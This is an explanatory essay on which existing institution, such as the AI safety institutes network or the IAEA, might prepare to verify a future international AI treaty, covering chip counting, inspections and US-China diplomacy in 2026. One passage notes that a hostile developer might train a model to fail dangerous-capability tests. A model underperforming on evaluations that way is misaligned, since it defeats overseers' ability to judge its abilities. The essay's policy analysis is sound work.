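# Which existing institution, if any, should prepare for an international AI verification body

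## What an AI verification body would do and why some want its expertise built early

An international AI verification body would have the mandate, staff and access to check whether states comply with an agreement on artificial intelligence. No such body exists, and as of December 2026 there is no treaty for it to verify, because no state has accepted a binding international limit on how it or its companies develop advanced AI. But presidents and AI companies now discuss such limits in public, and some people want verification expertise developed before any treaty is agreed.

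Four existing institutions are candidates for that work: the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards; and the UN's scientific panel on AI. Any of them might act as a standing predecessor, an existing institution that builds verification skills and methods before a treaty, then either hands them over to the verification body or becomes that body. The alternative is to wait and found a new body quickly once states want one.

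Verification is any process by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, uses nearly the same definition. It uses "Prover" for the inspected state, which must show that it complies, and "Verifier" for the verifying party, which checks. In a treaty between equals, each side plays both roles.

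### Checking a limit on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country would train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go. Training the largest models uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips and the data centers that house them are called compute.

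The verifying party would probably begin by counting chips. AI needs compute, data and algorithms, and Harack and colleagues point out that compute is the easiest to control because it is physical. The inspected state would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are, and the verifying party would compare the declaration with manufacturers' production and sales records. This is easier because few companies make such chips. Goldstein (2026) notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates semiconductor manufacturing. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and so might chips that China makes at home.

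A correct count at every declared site would still leave open whether the inspected state had others. To look for undeclared data centers, the verifying party can use satellite images and intelligence work, neither of which needs the other side's cooperation. These show the broad shape of a country's compute and power infrastructure. They work less well if developers can split one training run across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, which Harack and colleagues assume will become possible. (They make several such pessimistic assumptions on purpose, so that their conclusions survive bad news.)

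At declared sites, inspectors would confirm that the chips match the declaration and that nobody has moved or swapped them. Nuclear arms control shows how intrusive inspections can be. Under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each side could keep inspectors at certain facilities of the other around the clock to search every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on seals, cameras and tamper-evident equipment.

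The hardest task is to find out what the chips computed. The same chips can run a forbidden training job or permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, and inspectors cannot tell which by looking at them. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and data, but the inspected state would then have to reveal company secrets and perhaps military ones. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political problem for some agreements.

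To solve this problem, they propose that engineers install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers, and that the parties build a separate data center that both have checked and trust, which can run computations without revealing the inputs. The hardware could keep a tamper-evident record of what the chips did, and the shared center could test samples of that record against the treaty's rules and release only the verdict. Nobody has built this for a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but would become verifiable after some years of serious effort.

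Somebody must also judge disputed findings. An unexplained gap in a record might mean a hidden training run or a broken sensor. Under START I, a joint commission of American and Russian diplomats, officers and technical experts handled such questions in confidence and decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the commission and ordinary diplomacy settled the disputes that arose, although the need for consensus let either side block a finding. At the IAEA, by contrast, inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions, and the United States and China can each veto them, so either could block enforcement of a treaty between the two.

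These tasks all differ from evaluation, which means testing an AI model to learn what it can do or how it behaves. A treaty banning models with certain dangerous abilities would need a lot of evaluation, but one limiting the size of training runs would need little, because a run's size depends on the chips and electricity it uses. An institution can therefore be excellent at evaluation and know almost nothing about most of these tasks.

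### Methods, people, an institution and consent

A verification body needs methods, trained people, a legal institution and the consent of the states it inspects, and it can fail even with most of these in place. By 2022 the United States and Russia had decades of practice at inspecting each other's nuclear forces, experienced inspectors, and a commission under New START, the successor to START I. The methods were sound, but Russia halted on-site inspections that August. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention failed for a different reason. States consented to a ban without any formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it.

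Only states can give a verification body its mandate and the consent it needs. Researchers can develop its methods even when no treaty is expected. Future inspectors can learn the theory anywhere, but they can practice an inspection only in a data center whose owner lets them in.

Verification methods that expose less information can also make states more willing to consent. Wasil and colleagues mention that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared the method would expose proprietary information. A less revealing method might have met less resistance. The chance to reduce such resistance seems to be the best reason for starting early. Harack and colleagues similarly expect near-term research and policy work to reduce the costs and security worries that stand in the way of later agreements.

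### Whose inspectors, and what they check

States have found inspectors in three ways. They can use their own, as the United States and Russia did. The American government created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to train inspectors, organize their trips and escort the other side's inspectors around American sites. States can also found a new organization, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Or they can borrow inspectors, known as delegated inspectors, from an existing organization, as Iran and six world powers did when they relied on the IAEA for their 2015 nuclear deal.

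If a treaty included only the United States and China, their own inspectors would be the obvious choice to verify it, and the two governments might not want an international body. The case for an international body gets stronger as more countries join, because most of them could not afford their own AI inspectors and might not trust American or Chinese ones.

Treaty drafters can choose direct verification, in which the verifying party checks the activity itself, for instance by visiting the data center, or indirect verification, in which it confirms that a national regulator is checking it. Wasil and colleagues list certifying national regulators as a common proposal for an international AI institution. Indirect verification needs fewer staff and keeps foreign inspectors away from the chips, but it depends on the regulator's honesty. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting a certificate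 from a Chinese ministry, or Beijing accepting one from the US Commerce Department, when the question is whether the government itself is cheating.

### The dispute over starting early

The best-known case for urgency is *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, published on 4 June 2026. It discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark do not think this is inevitable, but they think it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They point out that the length of task AI models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months.

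They therefore want the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and they expect that Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But they think training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. They write that the world has built verification regimes before, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, but that the infrastructure and trust took decades to build and that "we don't have that long."

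The opposing view is that a verification body can be set up after states reach an agreement. Until they have decided what to limit, nobody knows exactly what inspectors will have to look for. Governments are also unlikely to give money, good staff or access to data centers to a body whose treaty may never be agreed. Once they badly want a treaty, they can provide all of these quickly, and a new organization built for the purpose may suit them better than an existing one with different habits and members.

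The INF Treaty offers some support to both sides of the debate over whether to start early. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out its share of the inspections, the year after the treaty, so the organization did not take decades to build. But according to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles toward the end of the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. If that is right, the methods came before the treaty and helped to cause it. People who disagree about starting early may be thinking of different requirements, some of the methods and others of the organization.

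The essay doesn't estimate how long it would take to develop verification methods for AI or propose which institution should develop them, beyond promising that the Anthropic Institute will do research with others. Goldstein, who agrees with the essay's warning, objects that its analysis of how to manage the transition never mentions China, without which a global pause is impossible. The objection also applies to preparation, because Beijing may refuse to trust methods that American companies and their allies develop alone, even if those methods work.

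Advocates of preparation can also mean quite different things by a predecessor:

- A host lends a new unit its legal status, offices and payroll. The unit's experts need not come from the host's own field.
- A training ground employs people on related work, and they move to the verification body when it opens.
- A source of methods develops and tests techniques that anyone can adopt later. It needs no inspectors and no right to enter anything.
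- The future body itself would take on the mandate when the treaty comes. For this the institution needs the right members and a constitution that allows the work, and the inspected states have to accept it.

An institution that is hopeless as the future body may be perfectly good as a source of methods.

### Talks and declarations up to December 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, the two countries agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes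 nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety shortly after the US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

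The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was slightly more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an unpromising place for a verification body to start. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they compare, with only limited prospects even after five years of serious effort.

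Other governments have called for more. On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it and asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and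 Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the United States did not either, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version of the text, lists verification with transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version also includes verification, but the Canadian version does not. In all three versions, the commitments cover common evaluation methods, outside testing of companies' models, and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents. They set no shared limits on risk and give no state the right to check another. To make evaluations comparable across countries, the signatories point to an existing network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,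 Evaluation and Science.

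## The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links ten AI safety institutes, although the British and American ones have dropped the word "safety" from their names. The institutes' staff probably know more about advanced AI than the staff of any other candidate, which helps explain why several proposals for a verification body build on the institutes. But their expertise is mostly in testing models with the companies' permission.

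### History and members

Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) lists Germany and Italy among the ten countries. By the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy were not members in their own right. China has never been a member of the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

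The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members chose the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK's institute, said the focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI."

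The network has no founding treaty and no inspectors, and its members have not promised to let each other into data centers. The experts at its meetings work for their own governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is a directorate of the country's science and technology ministry.

### What the network has produced

The members ran their first joint test in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test, which covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 the members tested models in ten languages, and then AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The members were mainly trying to compare testing methods, since two institutes can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores.

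The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. Some of the agreed points are very basic, such as that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start. More demanding points include that evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their results, check transcripts for signs that something went wrong, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. The members had not settled what evaluators should prioritize, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, whether every test needs a theory of how harm would come about, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

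Three members later published answers to some of these questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. France's institute advised evaluators with little money or time to begin with the decision their results are meant to inform. Canada's institute argued for disclosing as much as possible while withholding details that would help people misuse a model, such as test questions about weapons.

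The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document explains how to choose existing tests, run them and record the results. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The intended readers are outside evaluators, including those who work for businesses, and one of its examples is about hiring software. The members plan to turn to agents next.

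The network took 20 months from its first meeting to agree on guidance for one of the simplest kinds of evaluation, so it may not agree quickly on how to inspect a data center. But individual members can do more than the joint documents suggest. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and with recruiting good technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay.

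None of this work deals with counting chips, finding undeclared data centers or reconstructing what a computer did in the past. The part closest to verification is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who uses poor prompts may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. That mistake would matter a great deal if a government wanted its model to look weak. But inspectors would also have to establish that the model they received was the one the government used, a question that rarely comes up when a company volunteers for testing.

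The transparency-security tradeoff that inspectors face is a harder version of Canada's question about disclosure. Evaluators can protect sensitive material by leaving it out of their reports, but inspectors may need it as evidence.

### Belfield's path from evaluations to inspections

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the most detailed plan for turning the network into an inspection body. He proposed an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, help more countries benefit from AI, and verify compliance directly by monitoring companies and data centers. A rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify countries, which is closer to indirect verification, although Belfield sees the difference as one of degree.

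Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the institutes and the AI summits in five phases:

1. During 2025 the institutes would evaluate the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, and produce evidence about the dangers. National institutes have evaluated new models before release, though they have done so individually more than as a network.

2. The institutes would share data securely, test models together, exchange staff and divide up research topics. If they agreed on a method and their governments wrote it into regulations, it would become an international standard. The joint tests have taken place, but the July 2026 guidance binds nobody. Closer cooperation has come slowly even between allies. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised to share information about AI risks but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada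 renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

3. Governments would use the summits to agree which risks are too high and what safeguards they require. At Seoul they said they hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready before the next summit, in France. Two and a half years after Seoul, the Paris Call still contained no shared limits.

4. Monitoring would begin. The easy part is to compare what companies promised to publish with what they published. The hard part is remote monitoring, which would use cryptography to show how chips are being used without revealing the content of the computation. The network has published no work on either.

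5. The agency would try out audits and inspections at the largest data centers. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only a random sample of chips or racks, looking for signs that someone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The network has held no such trials.

By December 2026, the institutes had carried out the first phase and part of the second. The third phase depends on governments, which had not delivered it.

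Belfield called the path stylized and thought that building the agency might take years or decades, so the lack of inspections after two years doesn't refute the plan. But Favaro and Clark think AI may soon be able to build its successors. If they are right, inspections may come too late, because the plan leaves them until last.

The order of the phases also reflects what governments find easy more than what the engineering requires. Without waiting for agreed risk thresholds, a government could make up a rule, such as a one-week limit on training jobs, and test ways of verifying it in one of its own data centers. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to need years of work, which could begin while diplomats are still arguing about the third phase. The trial results might also help the diplomats by showing which rules can be verified.

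### Two proposals to give safety authorities more power

In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, met in Venice and proposed a body that would start with coordination and take on verification later. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their recommendations in full.

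The scientists wanted "an international body to bring together AI safety authorities" from different countries. It would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and "tripwires", and would eventually audit their safety regulations. Over time it could "set standards for and commit to using verification methods" to enforce each state's domestic rules. States might require compliance for access to their markets. The scientists did not name the network, which had yet to hold its first meeting. Its members are the kind of safety authorities they had in mind, except that China's is missing.

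As described, the body would mostly verify indirectly, by checking how states apply rules to their own developers. The scientists thought states would need to go further in the long run, so they also proposed funds for independent research on AI safety and verification. Part of the aim was to develop methods that would let one state check another's declarations of large training runs. They wanted international teams to develop these methods and try to break them, so that all sides would trust the result. For a standing predecessor to a verification body, this research seems the more useful half of the proposal, since it needs no treaty and the proposed body's auditing powers would need something close to one. The scientists suggested that the funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, which is far more than is now spent on verification.

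*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving the institutes much more authority. Under its conditional AI safety treaty, developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to accept audits of the model and of their own information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable.

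This treaty would make good use of evaluation, because auditors would have to judge what models can do. But someone would also have to find developers who crossed the compute threshold in secret, which gets harder as the threshold gets lower. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, and no inspectorate could find every such chip. Performing 10²⁵ in a month takes about ten thousand H100s, a cluster that would be much easier to find. Belfield's figures put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The network has no experience of searching for single chips or large clusters.

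The power to pause also raises a political difficulty. Either the network would need authority to stop an American company against the American government's wishes, or each institute would control only the companies in its own country, and other states would again be relying on a national regulator. Several institutes would need new powers even to control domestic companies. The UK's institute, for example, cannot make a company hand over a model or stop training one.

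### Willing companies and rival states

Critics can point out that the institutes have only practised on willing companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK's institute relies on the goodwill of AI companies, and that its model of testing before release has come under threat. Evaluators who find something odd can normally ask the company's engineers about it, but an inspected state may instruct its engineers to mislead them.

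Whether a developer cooperates also affects how well evaluations work. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes may still be harmless in practice. Answering biology exam questions, for example, is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. If the developer is hostile, failing the test is weaker evidence of safety, because the developer may have trained the model to fail. Writing about cooperative companies in 2024, the UK's institute said that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

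The institutes don't need a developer's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers release many of their best models this way, which let the AI Security Institute measure the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them about as capable as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Such tests provide useful information about a rival's models, but they can't show whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model or how many chips it used.

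The best argument for the institutes is that some of their people would be valuable to an inspectorate even if their procedures were not. Even if a data center keeps a tamper-evident record of its computations, as Harack and colleagues propose, someone has to recognize a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary customer traffic. That requires engineers with experience in training AI systems and in attacking them to find weaknesses, and the institutes employ such engineers. A verification body would still have to look elsewhere for chip designers, satellite analysts and people who have inspected hostile sites.

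So the institutes could plausibly train people for one of the professions that inspection needs. It would help if they gave some staff verification problems to work on. Nothing in the network's publications suggests that they have done this together.

### National interests and the absence of China

The American member of the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center promises to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It also wants its participation to reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence." It would be hard to persuade China that such a network could become a neutral inspectorate.

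The institutes' national loyalties would do less damage under a treaty between two powers, which would probably send their own inspectors anyway. The American center could help train American inspectors while a Chinese institute trained Chinese ones. National loyalty becomes a serious problem when many states have to rely on the same inspectors. Institutes could review each other's work, as OECD members review each other's policies, but for now nearly all the reviewers would be American allies.

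China's absence from the network is a harder problem to solve. Belfield saw the advantage of including every state that develops advanced AI, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was "more likely" because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at American restrictions on chip exports, and fear of Chinese espionage in the US and allied countries. These reasons also seem to apply to membership of the network.

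Belfield also saw a benefit in leaving China out. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, so they could sell those chips only to countries that accept the agency's standards. This approach might work on the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which Belfield mentions as large buyers, but it offers little to the United States and China if they want to check on each other.

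The network could easily find a Chinese counterpart. Belfield noted in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had committed to creating an institute, and named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, as one possibility. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's equivalent of the institutes. It is a coalition of existing organizations, so a foreign partner might not always know who speaks for the government. But the network already includes members as different as the EU and Kenya, so it could presumably work with such a coalition.

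The United States might not agree. US-China relations over AI were changeable in 2026. Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but in September the two governments set up their dialogue on AI. Full Chinese membership looks unlikely while the American center regards the network as a place to counter authoritarian influence.

A joint test would be an easier start. A Chinese institute and the network's members could download the same public model, run the same tests and compare scores, as the members did with Llama. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its own unreleased models or enter the other's buildings. If the scores differed, engineers from both sides would have to work out why, which is good practice for settling technical disputes. They would learn little about inspection but would get to know each other.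 The Venice meeting suggests that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a lot when governments let them talk.

### Whether Britain could start alone

A single institute could begin verification work without waiting for the other nine members. In August 2026, Tom Milton proposed in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's institute do so. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology and would probably benefit from the proposal, as he admits.

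The institute would start by reviewing verification systems that others are already building, including Amodo's. Its staff could try to defeat them, for instance by disguising model training as inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Milton thinks it could do this without paying any outside group. It would then ask AI companies which verification problems they most want solved, give grants to researchers and set up a permanent team. Later it would host experiments in which companies and other governments test the methods together. Milton wants the international ones to take place in 2027.

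Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification research aimed at international agreements, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. He has an interest in the answer, but the field would be tiny even if his estimates were several times too low. The British government can afford such a project. Its latest budget put £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

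Between 1988 and 1990, Milton writes, Britain staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. It could now stage mock AI inspections at Isambard, a national supercomputer, or at data centers in the zones it has set aside for AI development. The site's owner would be willing, but the inspectors could still face a hard test, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has people who could play a cheating state and try to get a forbidden training run past them. This answers much of the complaint that the institutes practice only with willing participants.

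Britain can learn only so much at home. It trains no frontier models and, as Milton concedes, has not managed to build large data centers. Equipment that works on Isambard may fail in an American cluster many times its size, and it can be tested there only if the company that owns the cluster agrees. Verification work might also harm the institute's relationship with AI companies, which share unreleased models with it voluntarily and might share less if they began to think it would later police them. Milton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both interested in verification, and that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI development. So the risk seems modest for now, but it is a reason to keep the verification team somewhat separate from the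 evaluators.

Beijing would have doubts too. Britain is a close American ally, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a British device for monitoring data centers also spies on them. Publishing the designs would help, and inviting Chinese engineers to attack the device would help more. They could do so during Milton's joint experiments, if Britain's security services tolerated it.

By early December 2026 the British government had not announced a verification team. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. One of the four guardrails Burnham wants would let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. As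 announced, this guardrail applies to companies, and Burnham did not say how one state would check another. But unlike the network, the G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the support of both. If Britain offered at the G20 to host joint verification experiments, the offer would at least reach Chinese officials.

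## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA sends inspectors around the world to check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It is the only one of the four candidates that employs people to inspect governments that may be hiding something. It opened in Vienna in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the UN General Assembly. It also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, from power stations to cancer treatment. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) reports that the agency now has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states.

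### Three meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

People use "an IAEA for AI" to mean three different proposals, only one of which would give the agency itself new work.

Most of them want to copy its design in a new organization. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in February 2026 that the world could set up a body like the IAEA to coordinate AI regulation, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Belfield's International AI Agency, which would grow out of the safety institutes, would both promote and police AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies the nuclear bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if they accept safeguards, the IAEA's name for its checks. Under the draft, a country could likewise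 keep using AI chips as long as a new agency could verify that it used them only for permitted work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a "vital role model" and proposes similar checks, including physical audits of data centers, chips that report on their own use, and identity checks on customers who rent computing power.

A more modest idea is to learn from the agency's staff and tools. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the agency's working methods would be useful for verifying AI, but takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

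The remaining possibility is to give the IAEA itself an AI task, which no government, leading AI company or prominent researcher appears to have proposed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention the IAEA as a model for a new body. The review excluded works that would extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI, so it could have missed a proposal to give the IAEA such a task.

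On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not mention him proposing the IAEA or any other institution to provide that oversight.

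Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, sounded unenthusiastic about AI governance in July 2026, while running to succeed Guterres. "I am not a big supporter of what some call AI governance," he told a Russian news agency, adding that nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to manage it. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) translates as "Grossi came out against global control of artificial intelligence", which is a little stronger than the words the article quotes. He did want some common criteria, and "minimum guarantees" obtained by working with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom. His objection about complexity also applies less to a treaty that limits one thing, such as the size of training runs,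 than to an attempt to manage all of AI. He spoke before the autumn's summits and declarations and may have changed position since.

### AI in the agency's own work

The IAEA's considerable work on AI concerns what AI can do for nuclear technology and what nuclear technology can do for AI. In January 2025 its Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors, held a three-day workshop on using AI in nuclear inspections. AI was already helping staff find relevant news and scientific articles and review surveillance footage, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). Participants concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend a conclusion on whether a country had kept its obligations. Grossi similarly says that a human must make the final decision when AI is used in office, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить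 решения за человеком* (2026).

That December the agency held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. Participants discussed how reactors could power data centers and how AI could help the nuclear industry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

None of this is verification of AI, though some of the technology might carry over. The workshop suggested using AI to spot unexpected movements in footage from nuclear sites, and similar software could presumably spot someone removing a rack of chips from a data center.

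### Krawec's comparison of nuclear and AI tools

Krawec examined 24 tools that the Department of Safeguards uses in "state evaluation", its roughly annual judgment of whether a country is keeping its nuclear obligations. The department draws on three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including published sources and tips from other governments. Analysts compare all three, so a false declaration may be contradicted by inspectors' measurements or by what the country's own scientists have published.

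For each tool, Krawec looked for one counterpart for AI model development and another for compute. He then rated how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could exist within a year or would take much longer. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has tested the tools on a data center. Krawec discusses three tools in detail.

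Of the IAEA's tools, the Open Source Information System would be the easiest to adapt to AI. It is a database of news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It labels each item with the country, the facility and the stage of nuclear fuel production, and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or rejects the item. This review takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could track model releases, patents, research papers and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. It would miss anything a government kept out of public view, but it could help inspectors decide where to look.

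Krawec gives voluntary reporting a middling rating. A state that must report to the IAEA once a year can choose to report every month, and it can add details that its agreements don't require, such as shipping routes or exports of natural uranium ore concentrates. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add how much compute they used, known cases of misuse, or what testers found when they attacked the model. Krawec thinks companies might do this to avoid stricter laws. But voluntary nuclear reports supplement mandatory ones, and there are no mandatory reports between states for AI, so a company could leave out an important training run.

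Many of the other tools are no use for AI because they depend on measuring nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes environmental sampling among the IAEA's main methods. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search it for particles of uranium or plutonium, but a forbidden training run leaves none. Hatz mentions two further differences that Sastry and colleagues pointed out. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, has no nuclear equivalent. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the store.

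### An inventory, from a nuclear plant to a data center

The third tool that Krawec discusses, the physical inventory listing, is closest to what most people imagine when they think of an inspection.

At a nuclear plant it starts with a boundary, which may enclose the whole site or only part of it. The operator counts and measures all the nuclear material inside and lists the type, quantity, exact location and form, for instance pellets or powder, along with any changes since the last report. The list goes to the IAEA in confidence. Inspectors visit to check it, and analysts work out whether the figures add up:

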